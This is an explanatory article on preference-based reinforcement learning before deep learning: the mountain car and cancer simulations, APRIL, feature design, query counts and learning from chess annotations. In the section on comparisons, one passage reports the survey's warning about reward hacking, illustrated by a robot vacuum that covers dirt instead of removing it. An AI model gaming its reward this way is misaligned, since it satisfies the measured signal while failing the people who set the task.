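# Scale limits and simulated judges in preference-based reinforcement learning before deep learning

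## How preference-based reinforcement learning worked before deep learning

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act by comparing its attempts at a task. A judge picks the better of two attempts, and an algorithm uses a series of these choices to improve the program's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead needs a numerical reward for every step the program takes. Researchers in machine learning and robotics worked out the main designs between about 2010 and 2016. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) put those designs into a common framework just as the first versions with deep neural networks were appearing.

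### The mountain car

The mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A car in a valley has to reach a flag near the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must back up the left slope and roll down to gain momentum, usually more than once.

The *state* at any moment consists of two numbers, the car's position x and its velocity v. The *action* a is −1 (accelerate left), 0 (coast) or +1 (accelerate right). Gym's *Mountain Car*, the documentation page of a widely used software version, gives the rules for getting from one time step to the next:

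v_new = v + 0.001·a − 0.0025·cos(3x)

x_new = x + v_new

The car's position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, its speed is capped at 0.07, and each run begins near the bottom, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. The flag is at 0.5 in *package fehu*, an OCaml port of the task. The engine adds at most 0.001 to the velocity per step, while gravity subtracts up to 0.0025 on the steepest stretch, so a car starting from the bottom at full throttle stalls partway up.

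A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in each state. For example, a good policy is to accelerate in whatever direction the car is already moving. Early researchers often used a small neural network that computed an acceleration from the car's position and velocity. The numbers inside the network are the *policy parameters*, and changing them changes the car's behaviour. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ).

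The usual *reward* in this task is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the flag. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a run of 110 steps has a return of −110. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward with γ = 1 and considered a policy good enough if it reached the flag in fewer than 75 steps.

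This reward causes a problem at the start of learning. If the experimenter cuts off failed runs after 1,000 steps, they all have a return of −1,000, whether the car idled at the bottom or nearly reached the goal. A judge comparing two failed runs can still prefer the one in which the car climbed higher.

### Why comparisons instead of rewards

Adding a bonus to the mountain car's reward for being far to the right would discourage the car from going left, which it has to do first. Wirth and colleagues describe this as the problem of reward shaping. The reward has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and the two are hard to balance. They also warn of reward hacking, where a policy collects the reward without doing the intended task. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it may cover the dirt instead of removing it.

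Some outcomes have no natural numerical value. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a chemotherapy simulation that Zhao and colleagues had published in 2009. In it, a program sets the monthly dose, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic to the patient. Zhao's group had to choose four thresholds and eight scores to turn these effects into rewards, and noticed that the choices strongly influenced the results. They set the patient's death at −60. An infinite penalty would not work, because every treatment in the simulation carries some risk of death. Every policy would then have an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm could not rank a careful treatment above a reckless one.

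Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with comparisons. A treatment under which the patient survives beats one under which the patient dies, and two fatal treatments are incomparable. If the patient survives under both, they compared toxicity and tumour size separately, with no formula for trading one against the other. When one treatment leaves a smaller tumour but the other is less toxic, the two may also be incomparable, so the algorithm has to work with a partial order.

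Swarm robotics supplied a different motive, because an engineer can say what many small robots should achieve together but not what each one should do. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives this as the reason nobody can write down a reward for the individual robot. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) had likened the task to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets something done. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, was hard to apply because an expert can hardly put herself in the place of a swarm robot and show it what to do. Simulation was unattractive too, because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots and because real robots differ slightly from one another. The expert can, however, watch two behaviours and say which is closer to what she wants.

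In some domains, people have already made the comparisons that preference-based reinforcement learning needs. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of annotated chess games, in which annotators mark moves on a scale from blunder to excellent. These marks rank the moves but do not measure how much each one changes the chance of winning.

The poster *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, called comparison the least demanding way to use human expertise, since it takes only a few bits of information from the expert. This also makes learning harder, because one answer to "which is better?" carries at most one bit. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues aimed to learn a competent policy from between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

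### The learning loop

Most methods followed the same cycle. The algorithm ran one or more policies and recorded the trajectories. It picked two of them and asked the judge to compare them, a request called a *query*. It then stored the answer, refit its model of the judge's preferences, and searched for a policy that did better according to that model. The new policy supplied trajectories for the next cycle.

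Take the mountain car, with a model that scores a trajectory by a weighted sum:

U(τ) = θᵀψ(τ)

Here ψ(τ) is a short list of *features*, numbers computed from the trajectory, and θ is the list of weights that the algorithm has to find. Suppose the two features are the furthest right the car got and the fraction of the run it spent to the left of its starting point, −0.5. In run A the policy holds the throttle to the right, so the car stalls at about −0.27 and never goes left of its starting point. Its features are (−0.27, 0). The judge prefers run B, in which the car rocks back and forth, spends 40% of the time to the left of its starting point and gets as far right as 0.03. Run B's features are (0.03, 0.4), which are invented numbers.

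Akrour and colleagues turned each answer into a constraint, using the mathematics of the support vector machine, a standard classification method. The preferred run must outscore the other by at least 1, and the algorithm takes the smallest weights that manage this:

minimise ½‖θ‖² + C·Σξᵢ, subject to θᵀψ(better) − θᵀψ(worse) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each answer i

The slack terms ξᵢ let the algorithm violate a constraint for a penalty set by C, which matters when the judge's answers contradict each other. For runs A and B, the solution is θ = (1.2, 1.6). The larger weight is on time spent on the left, because a single comparison is not enough to determine which difference the judge cared about.

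The search for a better policy then finds a bad one, which holds the throttle to the left for the whole run. This run, C, has features of (−0.5, 1) and a score of 1.0, well above run B's 0.68. The algorithm shows the judge C and B, the judge prefers B, and this second constraint moves the weights to about (2.55, 0.59), so that getting to the right now matters most. Two answers were enough here only because there were two features and the second query happened to expose the mistake.

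So the choice of query matters a good deal. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues selected the next run by its estimated value plus a bonus for visiting states unlike those in earlier runs. They needed the bonus because a state that no earlier run had visited has a weight of zero in the model, so the model by itself gives no credit for finding it. *APRIL* used a more principled rule. It considers all the weights θ that fit the answers so far, and rates a candidate run τ against the best run yet, τ*, by

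E_θ[max(U(τ), U(τ*))]

A run gets a high rating if it scores far above the current best under some of the plausible weights, even if it scores below it under others. Calculating this rating exactly required too much computation, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it.

The policy search runs many policies without querying the expert about each one. In the 2011 version, the algorithm drew random variations of the current policy parameters, ran each variant, and kept the one with the highest rating. The expert saw only the winner of many such rounds. Wirth and colleagues point out that runs are often easy to produce and mostly automatic, while queries take human time, yet many methods queried every pair of trajectories they generated.

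A judge could also compare single states or single actions. Wirth and colleagues regard this as harder for the judge, who has to foresee where the state or action will lead, whereas a whole trajectory shows the outcome. But comparing trajectories is harder for the algorithm, which must work out which parts of the trajectory led to the preference (the temporal credit assignment problem). Both trajectories also had to start from the same state. Otherwise the judge might prefer one because of an easier start rather than a better policy, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could separate the two.

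The basic query from this period is still in use. *CRED* (2026), a method for generating informative queries, works by asking a person which of two trajectories she prefers and fitting reward weights to the answers.

### Policy, preference model or utility function

The model in the mountain car example is a *utility function*, which estimates how much the judge values a trajectory. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected utility. Other methods learn a policy directly, without estimating utility. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did this by keeping a probability distribution over policy parameters and shifting it towards policies whose trajectories are close to the ones the judge preferred. An intermediate design is the *preference model*, which predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues built theirs by sampling states, trying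 every action in each, following the current policy afterwards, and comparing the outcomes. They then trained a separate classifier for each pair of actions and selected the action with the most votes. This requires k(k−1)/2 classifiers for k actions, or three for the mountain car's three actions.

Utility functions were the most popular choice, used in eleven of the fifteen entries in Wirth and colleagues' overview of algorithms. They were attractive because a utility function can score any number of new trajectories without another query. But if the estimate is wrong, the policy search will find where it is wrong, as in run C. The alternatives had other drawbacks. Wilson's approach needs a sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many tasks. Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided distances by ranking policies according to how often their runs won comparisons,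 but they needed fresh answers for every new pair of policies. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in a preliminary survey also titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the preference model of Fürnkranz and colleagues needs a great many comparisons because each answer updates one pair of actions in one state.

### The work of 2010 to 2016

Zucker and colleagues used comparisons between states in 2010. In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag in Paris published *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, and Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Park, a group from Darmstadt and Marburg, published the first version of their policy iteration method. The full account of that method appeared in 2012. *APRIL* was published the same year, as were papers by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, by Sugiyama and colleagues, and by Runarsson and Lucas. Busa-Fekete and colleagues and Jain and colleagues published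 their methods in 2013, and Gritsenko and Berenson followed in 2014. Kupcsik and colleagues applied comparisons to a robot that hands objects to people in 2015, and Christian Wirth and co-authors published another method in 2016.

Most of these researchers tested their methods on small control problems, usually with a program that answered the queries by reading a known score. Why were the methods limited to small problems, and what can experiments without human judges show about learning from people's judgements?

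## The tasks and robots used in the experiments

Nearly all of these methods were tested on toy problems that reinforcement learning researchers had used for years. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists 17 test problems from before 2017, and no entry covers more than four of them. Nine are small simulations, five are robot tasks, and the other three are chess, Othello and a collection of dialogues.

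### The simulated tasks

Besides the mountain car, six simulations account for most of the experiments:

- In the cart-pole task, also known as the inverted pendulum, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced upright on it.
- In the bicycle task, it turns the handlebars and shifts the rider's weight to stop a bicycle from falling over.
- The acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed point like a gymnast from a bar, and the program has to swing it up using only a motor at the "hips".
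- In pendulum swing-up, a single pendulum starts out hanging down, and the program has to swing it upright.
- The grid world has 25 cells, and the program moves up, down, left or right or stays put, with half of its moves failing at random.
- The cancer task is the chemotherapy simulation by Zhao and colleagues.

The grid world came from *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014). It is easy for ordinary reinforcement learning, but according to the survey, some cells have such similar rewards that they are hard to tell apart by comparison.

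The cancer simulator shows how little machinery these tasks needed. Fürnkranz and colleagues give its rules for one month as:

tumour_new = tumour + 0.15·max(toxicity, toxicity₀) − 1.2·(dose − 0.5)

toxicity_new = toxicity + 0.1·max(tumour, tumour₀) + 1.2·(dose − 0.5)

The subscript 0 marks the value at the start of treatment, and a tumour that shrinks to zero never comes back. The only other part of the patient model is a monthly risk of death, which rises with the sum of tumour size and toxicity. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues started every patient with a tumour size of 1.3 and a toxicity of 0. Without the random noise they added, a full dose of 1 brings these to 0.7 and 0.73 after a month, and a dose of 0.5 brings them to 1.3 and 0.13. The sum is 1.43 either way because the two dose terms cancel. They preferred the treatment with the lower sum after twelve months, a criterion that could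 not have distinguished between doses after a single month.

### Robots, games and dialogues

*Programming by Feedback* used a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, which had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. Akrour and colleagues reduced this task to a problem with 13 states and three actions, and then made a larger version with 20 states. Each run lasted ten actions. The target was at least five actions away in the smaller version and ten in the larger, so the robot could not waste any actions in the larger version.

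The survey's other robot tasks are handing over an object, planning paths for a robot arm, unhanging a wheel and moving over terrain. Akrour and colleagues were motivated by swarm robots in 2012, but they tested *APRIL* on the mountain car and the cancer task and left large-scale robotics for later.

Several studies used something other than a toy problem with a reward. Jain and colleagues used feedback from a user to plan movements for a simulated robot arm in 35 household tasks, such as pouring water, moving a glass past a laptop and carrying a knife near a person. Wirth and Fürnkranz derived over two million preferences from human annotators' marks in chess databases. Sugiyama and colleagues worked with human dialogue and turned numerical ratings into preferences. Runarsson and Lucas trained an Othello program without a judge, by assuming that the move a player made was better than the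 alternatives. Kupcsik and colleagues had a real robot arm hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running.

### The sizes of the experiments

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used four toy benchmarks, including the acrobot, the cart-pole and the bicycle, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann also used toy problems, namely the grid world, the bicycle, the swing-up and the acrobot, in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

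In the table, "not stated" means the paper gives no figure, and a dash marks a gap in the census. "None" under utility features means the method has no utility function. The query counts for Wilson and colleagues are those Akrour and colleagues reported in 2014.

| Paper | Task | State variables | Utility features | Policy parameters | Queries | Repeated runs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
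| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Cart-pole | 2 | none | not stated | no total stated | 10 per setting | program |
| | Mountain car | 2 | none | not stated | no total stated | 10 per setting | program |
| | Cancer | 2 | none | not stated | 60 per sampled state | not stated | program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | 2 | grows during learning | 37 | about 15 | 101 | program |
| | Cancer | 2 | grows during learning | 397 | about 15 | 101 | program |
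| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Cart-pole | – | none | – | about 15 | – | program |
| | Bicycle | – | none | – | about 20 | – | program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Grid world | 25 cells | 25 | one action per cell | 30 | 21 | program |
| | Nao, smaller task | 13 states | not stated | not stated | 10 | 5 | not stated |
| | Nao, larger task | 20 states | not stated | not stated | 24 | 5 | not stated |
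| | Cart-pole | 2 | 9 | not stated | 2 | 48 | program |
| | Bicycle | 4 | not stated | 210 | 15 | 21 | program |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Grid world | 25 cells | 25 | a table over the cells | about 25 | 20 | program |
| | Bicycle | not stated | 400 | no fixed number | 26 | 20 | program |
| | Swing-up | not stated | 700 | no fixed number | 41 | 20 | program |
| | Acrobot | not stated | 300 | no fixed number | 16 | 10 | program |
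| Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012 | Chess | a board position | 15 | none | 2.12 million | – | people |
| Jain and colleagues, 2013 | Path planning | – | – | none | 20 rounds of feedback | – | person |
| Kupcsik and colleagues, 2015 | Handing over a bottle | – | – | – | unclear | 5 | person |

The 2016 policies have no fixed number of parameters because they are Gaussian processes, which are statistical models built around the data points themselves. The chess and path-planning methods have no separate policy to adjust, since they search for the move or path with the highest utility. The query counts for 2016 follow from the procedure, which had two comparisons in the first round and one in each later round. These are counts of queries asked, whereas several of the others are counts of queries needed to reach good behaviour.

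Fürnkranz and colleagues used 60 comparisons per state in the cancer task. They allowed four doses, which makes six pairs, and compared ten pairs of simulated treatments for each pair of doses. They trained on 1,000 simulated patients, so even one state per patient would mean 60,000 comparisons.

The continuous simulations have two or four state variables in the papers that give a number. All the papers that specify the judge for the toy problems used a program. *Programming by Feedback* doesn't state explicitly who compared the Nao robot's runs, although Akrour and colleagues had reported training a robot with a human expert the year before.

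### What made these tasks convenient

A program could use the known reward to answer the queries, and the experimenter could use it to measure how good the learned policy was, while the learner saw only the answers. Akrour and colleagues emulated the expert in *APRIL* for reproducibility, they wrote. Emulation also allowed experiments to be repeated with almost no extra effort. Their mountain car result used about 1,500 answers, from 15 queries in each of 101 runs, and the cancer task, which they ran at four noise levels, used about 6,000. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried 75 combinations of settings ten times each, or 750 experiments for each version of a task.

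The simulators also needed little computation. A run in *Programming by Feedback* took less than a minute on an ordinary processor, or ten minutes for the Nao. Fürnkranz and colleagues plot learning curves for the cart-pole that extend to 100 million simulated actions. Each action lasts a tenth of a second in the simulation, so a physical cart would need almost four months to perform that many.

Many of the runs were also short. A cancer treatment lasted 6 or 12 steps, a swing-up lasted 60, and a bicycle ride in the 2016 experiments lasted 50. Wilson and colleagues made short runs part of their method because they thought people would find snippets easier to judge than whole solutions. They showed their simulated expert 10 steps at a time, or 300 for the bicycle, whose simulator uses such short steps that 300 of them cover a few seconds of riding.

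Some episodes were long, though. The mountain car in *APRIL* could run for 1,000 steps, the cart-pole in *Programming by Feedback* for 3,000, and the bicycle for 30,000. If that bicycle simulator had a similar time scale, a successful ride lasted several minutes. A program can score the ride at once, but a person would have to watch it, or at least enough of it to see that the bicycle wasn't going to fall.

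Finally, a simulator can return to the same state as often as the experimenter likes. In *APRIL*, every mountain car started at position −0.5 with no speed. Fürnkranz and colleagues could restart the simulator from each of their sampled states to compare the actions there. Wilson and colleagues also varied the starting state from query to query, but gave both runs in a pair the same start. This requires a simulator that can start in any state, and some idea of which states are useful starting points. For the bicycle, for instance, it makes sense to leave out states in which it has already crashed. Akrour and colleagues objected in 2014 that choosing good starting states takes a fair amount of expertise about the task.

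### Runs that start in different states

An easy starting position can make a poor policy look good. In an invented example, one mountain car starts near the flag and takes 30 steps to reach it when 10 would have been enough, while another starts at the bottom of the valley and takes 110 steps when the best possible was 105. A judge who counts steps prefers the first run, even though its policy wasted 20 steps and the other wasted only 5. An algorithm that imitates the preferred run therefore learns from the worse policy.

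One remedy, which Wirth and colleagues suggested in their survey, would be to take the value of the starting state into account. If V(s₀) is the return to be expected from the starting state s₀, the comparison would be between

return(τ) − V(s₀)

for each of the two runs. With V set to the best possible return, the first car gets −30 − (−10) = −20 and the second −110 − (−105) = −5, so the second one wins. The difficulty is that V depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't have. It would need to estimate V from the same few answers that it uses to learn everything else.

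How much this matters depends on the method and the judge. A method whose utility function adds up a value for every state visited can, in principle, still learn from the two cars if the judge also adds up rewards. The preferred run then has the higher total wherever it started, so the comparison is a valid constraint on the weights. A person might instead make allowances for the harder start, and the algorithm could not detect this from her answer.

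The 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues assumes a single starting state but allows for several by adding a virtual state before them, which leads at random to one of the real ones. Formally, every run then begins in the same state. However, the judge still sees one car start near the flag and another at the bottom, so the random start adds noise to her answer.

Only a simulated patient can take two different treatments from the same first day, so the survey lists the single starting state as one of the assumptions that kept these methods out of settings that can't be simulated.

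### Five to forty preferences, and no common benchmark

According to the survey, the best methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on the toy problems. Most of the counts in the table are in or near this range. But "optimal" is too strong a word for some of the results. On the swing-up task, for example, all the variants that Wirth and colleagues tried in 2016 had trouble getting past a plateau at a reward of about −1,900.

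These counts are a poor basis for ranking the methods, because a query provided very different amounts of information in different experiments. Akrour and colleagues made such a comparison in 2014, setting their two queries on the cart-pole against about 15 for Wilson and colleagues. The judge in the 2014 experiment ranked runs of up to 3,000 steps by how long the pole stayed up. The expert in Wilson and colleagues' experiment compared two 10-step snippets per query, so 15 queries covered 300 steps in total, a tenth of one full-length run. The two queries may well have covered more steps than the 15.

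The bicycle results are also hard to compare. In 2014 the policy was a neural network and a ride could last 30,000 steps, while in 2016 the policy was a Gaussian process and the ride stopped after 50 steps. The 2016 paper warns that the two set-ups are not directly comparable. The cancer task also changed between papers. Fürnkranz and colleagues used patients with random starting conditions, treated for six months with four possible doses, and left some pairs of treatments unranked. *APRIL* used one standard patient, treated for twelve months with any dose between 0 and 1, and ranked every pair by a single sum.

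There were a few fair comparisons. For the grid world, Wirth and colleagues gave up their usual type of policy in 2016 to compare their method directly with *Programming by Feedback*, and their method did better. On the acrobot, they used the same set-up as an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. After 15 rounds, the median policy finished in about 211 steps, compared with 385 for the earlier method. A random policy rarely gets the acrobot up within 500 steps, and the judge cannot choose between two failed runs, so the experimenters had to make sure that every experiment produced a usable preference within the first three rounds.

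Wirth and colleagues concluded in their survey that the algorithms could not be compared satisfactorily. Researchers had started from the same classic problems but then added noise, removed the conditions that end a run, or changed the features and the limits on actions. The field still had no shared evaluation framework in 2017, and the researchers behind many of the algorithms ignored questions that such a framework might have forced them to address, such as whether a learned policy generalises.

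## Why the utility functions needed designed features

The test problems had few state variables, but most methods with a utility function did not learn from those variables directly. A researcher chose a list of features, and the algorithm then learned how much weight to give each one. Wirth and colleagues observe in their survey that this leaves the user to choose good features, which usually takes expert knowledge of the task. In return, the algorithm could learn a utility function with few weights from few answers.

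### Three answers about a glass of water

With the linear utility U(τ) = θᵀψ(τ) from the mountain car example, a preference for run τ₁ over run τ₂ means that

θᵀ(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) > 0

The algorithm therefore needs only Δ, the features of the preferred run minus those of the other run. Each answer rules out half of the space of possible weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so the support vector machine fixes the scale by requiring a margin of 1.

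Suppose a robot arm has to carry a glass of water past a laptop. The three features of a path are its smallest distance from the laptop (in tens of centimetres), the greatest tilt of the glass (in tens of degrees) and the time taken (in tens of seconds). The judge gives three answers, using numbers made up for this example, and the penalty C is 100, as in *APRIL*.

| Answer | The preferred path, compared with the other | Δ | Weights after this answer |
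|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm further from the laptop, 10 seconds slower | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| 2 | 10 seconds faster | (0, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 3 | 10 cm closer to the laptop, 20° less tilt | (−1, −2, 0) | (2, −1.5, −1) |

After the first answer, the model gives slowness and distance from the laptop equal weight, because the preferred path was both slower and farther away. The second answer corrects this. The weight on tilt stays at zero until the judge compares two paths that differ in tilt. Until then, a path that empties the glass over the laptop can score as well as one that keeps the glass level.

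Suppose the researcher had left tilt off the list. If a is the weight on distance and b is the weight on time, the three answers require a + b > 0, −b > 0 and −a > 0. These add up to 0 > 0, so no weights can satisfy all three, even though the judge never contradicted herself. The algorithm has to violate at least one constraint, just as it would if the judge had made a mistake, and more answers about the same two features won't resolve the conflict.

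The researcher also has to choose the units. If tilt were measured in single degrees instead of tens of degrees, a weight a tenth of the size would have the same effect. Because the objective penalises large weights, the algorithm would then rely on tilt more readily.

Other researchers fitted the same weighted sum differently. According to the survey, Jain and colleagues moved the weights a small step in the direction of Δ after each answer, without solving an optimisation problem. In 2016, Wirth and colleagues kept every weight between −1 and 1 and maximised the total of the utility differences, counting a difference in the wrong direction double. None of these procedures can make up for a missing feature.

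### How many answers it takes to find the weights

Why not give the algorithm every feature anyone can think of? One reason is that an answer carries at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ sets of weights. Only the direction of θ matters, and the possible directions in d dimensions form a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Covering that surface with patches of radius ε takes roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) patches, so finding the right patch takes about

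(d − 1)·log₂(1/ε) answers

For ε = 0.1, an angle of about 6°, the formula gives 27 answers for 9 features, 80 for 25, 329 for 100 and about 2,300 for 700. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula leaves out constants and assumes that the judge never errs and that every query splits the remaining possibilities evenly.

The experiments used far fewer queries than features. The 2014 cart-pole experiment had 9 features and used 2 queries, and the 2016 swing-up experiment had 700 features and used 41 queries. The algorithms cannot have determined the judge's weights from so few answers, but finding a good policy only requires the model to rank the best achievable runs correctly. How it would rank runs that the policy search never produces doesn't matter.

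A 2011 grid-world experiment by Akrour and colleagues shows how much designed features can shrink a search. A robot had to cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one and stay there. There are 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion, but the features distinguished only 6,334 of them, and picking one out of 6,334 takes about 13 bits. The algorithm found an optimal policy after about 30 calls to the simulated expert. Each call could provide more than one bit because the expert ranked the new run among all the earlier ones. However, a search that ignored the expert's preferences and only looked for unfamiliar behaviour found an optimal policy in about 20 steps. The task was therefore small enough to solve without learning a utility function, and the 30 calls are weak evidence that the preferences were informative.

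In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues expected the judge to make some mistakes, but assumed that some set of weights would always fit every answer, because there would be few answers relative to the number of features. This kept the calculation simple. It also means that a wrong answer needn't conflict with the others, so the algorithm may fit it without any sign of an error.

A judge can give more than one bit at a time. Kupcsik and colleagues let people add a rating from 1 to 10, which can carry up to 3.3 bits, and mixing ratings with comparisons seemed to improve the results. However, according to the survey, people may not be able to convey this extra information reliably.

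### Choosing queries in 10 to 100 dimensions

When answers are scarce, an algorithm can try to choose better questions. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues tested whether their selection rule still helped as the number of features grew. The test used randomly generated vectors, with no robot or control task. For each run, they drew a random unit vector of hidden weights and 1,000 random candidates, each a list of d numbers whose absolute values added up to 1. At every step, the rule picked a candidate, and a program used the hidden weights to compare it with the best one so far. The score was the hidden utility of the best candidate found. They tested d = 10, 20, 50 and 100 and averaged the results over 101 runs.

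They compared their rule with three others: a slower estimate of the same quantity, which drew 10,000 sets of weights consistent with the answers; random choice; and picking the candidate with the largest single coordinate. Their rule stayed close to the slower estimate, though somewhat less so in higher dimensions. The largest-coordinate rule did surprisingly well in the early steps when d was small, but fell behind as d grew. Random choice caught up with their rule as d increased.

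The fast rule approximates the average of all the plausible weights with the centre of the largest ball that fits among them, and this approximation is less accurate in higher dimensions. The slower estimate also gets worse, because 10,000 samples cover a 100-dimensional space much more thinly than a 10-dimensional one.

Some of the narrowing may also come from the test's setup. The absolute values of the numbers in each candidate sum to 1, so the numbers get smaller as d grows, and so do the differences in utility between candidates. The standard deviation of the utilities is about 0.13 at d = 10 and 0.014 at d = 100. Any two rules would therefore be closer in absolute terms at higher d. Even so, the test gives no reason to think that carefully chosen queries could make up for a long list of features.

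### Features from the robot's own readings

Akrour and colleagues did not want to depend on features designed by an expert, because in swarm robotics nobody knows in advance which ones matter. In 2011 they had the robot build its own. At each time step, the robot recorded its sensor readings and motor commands as a list of numbers. If this list differed from every stored example by more than ε in at least one number, the robot stored it as the centre of a new cluster. A run's features were the shares of time it spent in each cluster. When a later run added a cluster, earlier runs got a zero for it, so the answers already given about them remained usable.

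Akrour and colleagues simulated a robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors, which produced fewer than 1,000 clusters with ε = 0.45. In a maze, the robot reached the target zone after the simulated expert had seen 39 policies on average. Without a utility function, when the expert had to judge every candidate, it took 140. They also tried fitting the utility to the 121 weights of the robot's neural network instead of the clusters. This version learned very little and needed as many expert judgements as having no utility function. A small change in a network weight can turn a robot left instead of right at an obstacle and change everything that follows, so similar weights don't imply similar behaviour.

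The clusters needed no knowledge of the task, but they had several weaknesses:

- The number of clusters grows very quickly as ε shrinks. If all ten readings varied independently, halving ε would multiply the clusters by about 1,000. Real readings are correlated, which slows the growth, but Akrour and colleagues still called it the main limitation of their approach.
- Different places can look the same to the robot. The infrared sensors had a range of 6 cm, so all the locations far from a wall fell into the same clusters, whether they were near the target or not.
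- Shares of time don't show how long a run lasted. They add up to 1, so giving every cluster the same negative weight gives every run the same utility. This makes it impossible to express "finish sooner" by penalising every time step, as the usual mountain car reward does. Akrour and colleagues mention the discounted total time in each cluster as an alternative.
- Shares of time don't show the order of events either. A robot that puts down a glass and then wipes the table can get the same features as one that does it the other way round.

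Another weakness is that the model has no information about which clusters are neighbours. Akrour and colleagues worked through a simple case on paper, a chain of states in which the judge prefers whichever run gets further to the right. Suppose one run reaches state 3 and a better one reaches state 7, and each state has a feature that is 1 if the run visited it. The support vector machine gives a weight of ¼ to each of the states 4, 5, 6 and 7, and zero to state 8 and all later states. A person would guess from the trend that state 8 is better still, but the algorithm treats the states as unrelated labels, so it cannot extrapolate and needs an exploration bonus to reach state 8.

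The tests in *APRIL* show how much the outcome depended on what the features included. Akrour and colleagues compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. On the cancer task, inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in its second iteration. They suggested that the state with no tumour and no toxicity got a large weight because the demonstrated treatment spent much of its time there. On the mountain car, it took about seven iterations, which they blamed on the lack of expert features. The run stops as soon as the car reaches the top, so the goal never appears among the features, and the algorithm can only learn that everywhere else is bad.

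### Sixteen features or 650 in chess

In chess, researchers could separate the shortage of answers from the choice of features, because annotators had already supplied millions of comparisons. The fullest account is Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which builds on his work with Fürnkranz. Wirth took 86,767 annotated games from a commercial database. The annotators, many of them grandmasters, had marked moves and had also rated positions on a scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. When one position in a game was rated better for White than another, Wirth recorded a preference for it. He compared positions only within the same game, since one annotator may call an advantage decisive where another calls it moderate. This gave him 5.05 million preferences between positions and 190,000 between moves.

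He used them to set the weights in Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program that scores a position by a weighted sum of features and searches ahead for the best score it can reach. The simple version had 16 features, such as the difference in the total value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the value of the pieces under attack. The complex version had 650, including 576 that each gave the value of a type of piece on a particular square. The simple features contained at least as much knowledge of chess, because Cuckoo's programmer had already combined the detailed values into 16 totals, and the algorithm only had to weigh these against each other.

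The simple version played better. It stopped improving once Wirth had used a quarter of the games (about 2.1 million position preferences, including some artificial ones described below). The complex version was still improving when he had used all the games, and its results varied much more between runs. Neither version matched the program's original hand-tuned weights.

Fixing 650 weights takes roughly 2,200 answers by the formula above, and Wirth had over two thousand times as many. So the formula gives a lower limit, which real data can far exceed. His answers came from positions the annotators had chosen to mark, and many presumably repeated what others had already shown.

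The choice of positions also biased the weights. With all the weights scaled to the same total, the simple version gave the difference in material a weight of 0.13, compared with 1 in the original program, and gave threatened pieces 2.84 instead of 1. Wirth attributes this to annotators' preference for interesting positions. They have little reason to mark a position where a player has lost a queen for nothing, because it is obviously bad. Most of the marked positions with a missing queen are therefore brilliant sacrifices, and an algorithm can learn from them that queens don't matter much.

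To correct this, he took positions that were already lost and removed another piece from the losing side, which produced extra preferences about hopeless positions. The weight on material rose to 0.34 and the program played better. When he also added positions in which a player had resigned, the results got slightly worse, but within the margin of error.

In earlier experiments, Wirth and Fürnkranz found that non-linear functions could predict preferences between unseen positions better than linear ones. They did not try non-linear functions in the chess program, because slower evaluation would let it examine fewer positions ahead.

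### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A linear utility can still represent a curved preference if the features themselves are curved. In 2016, Wirth and colleagues used *radial basis functions*, bumps centred on states that the algorithm has already visited:

φⱼ(s) = exp(−‖s − cⱼ‖² / 2h²)

Each feature is close to 1 when the state s is near the centre cⱼ and falls towards 0 further away, at a rate set by the width h. The utility of a state is a weighted sum of these features, and the utility of a run is the discounted sum of its states' utilities. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use the utility as a reward only if the sum over states is linear, so any nonlinearity must come from the features of the individual states. The features are an example of a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

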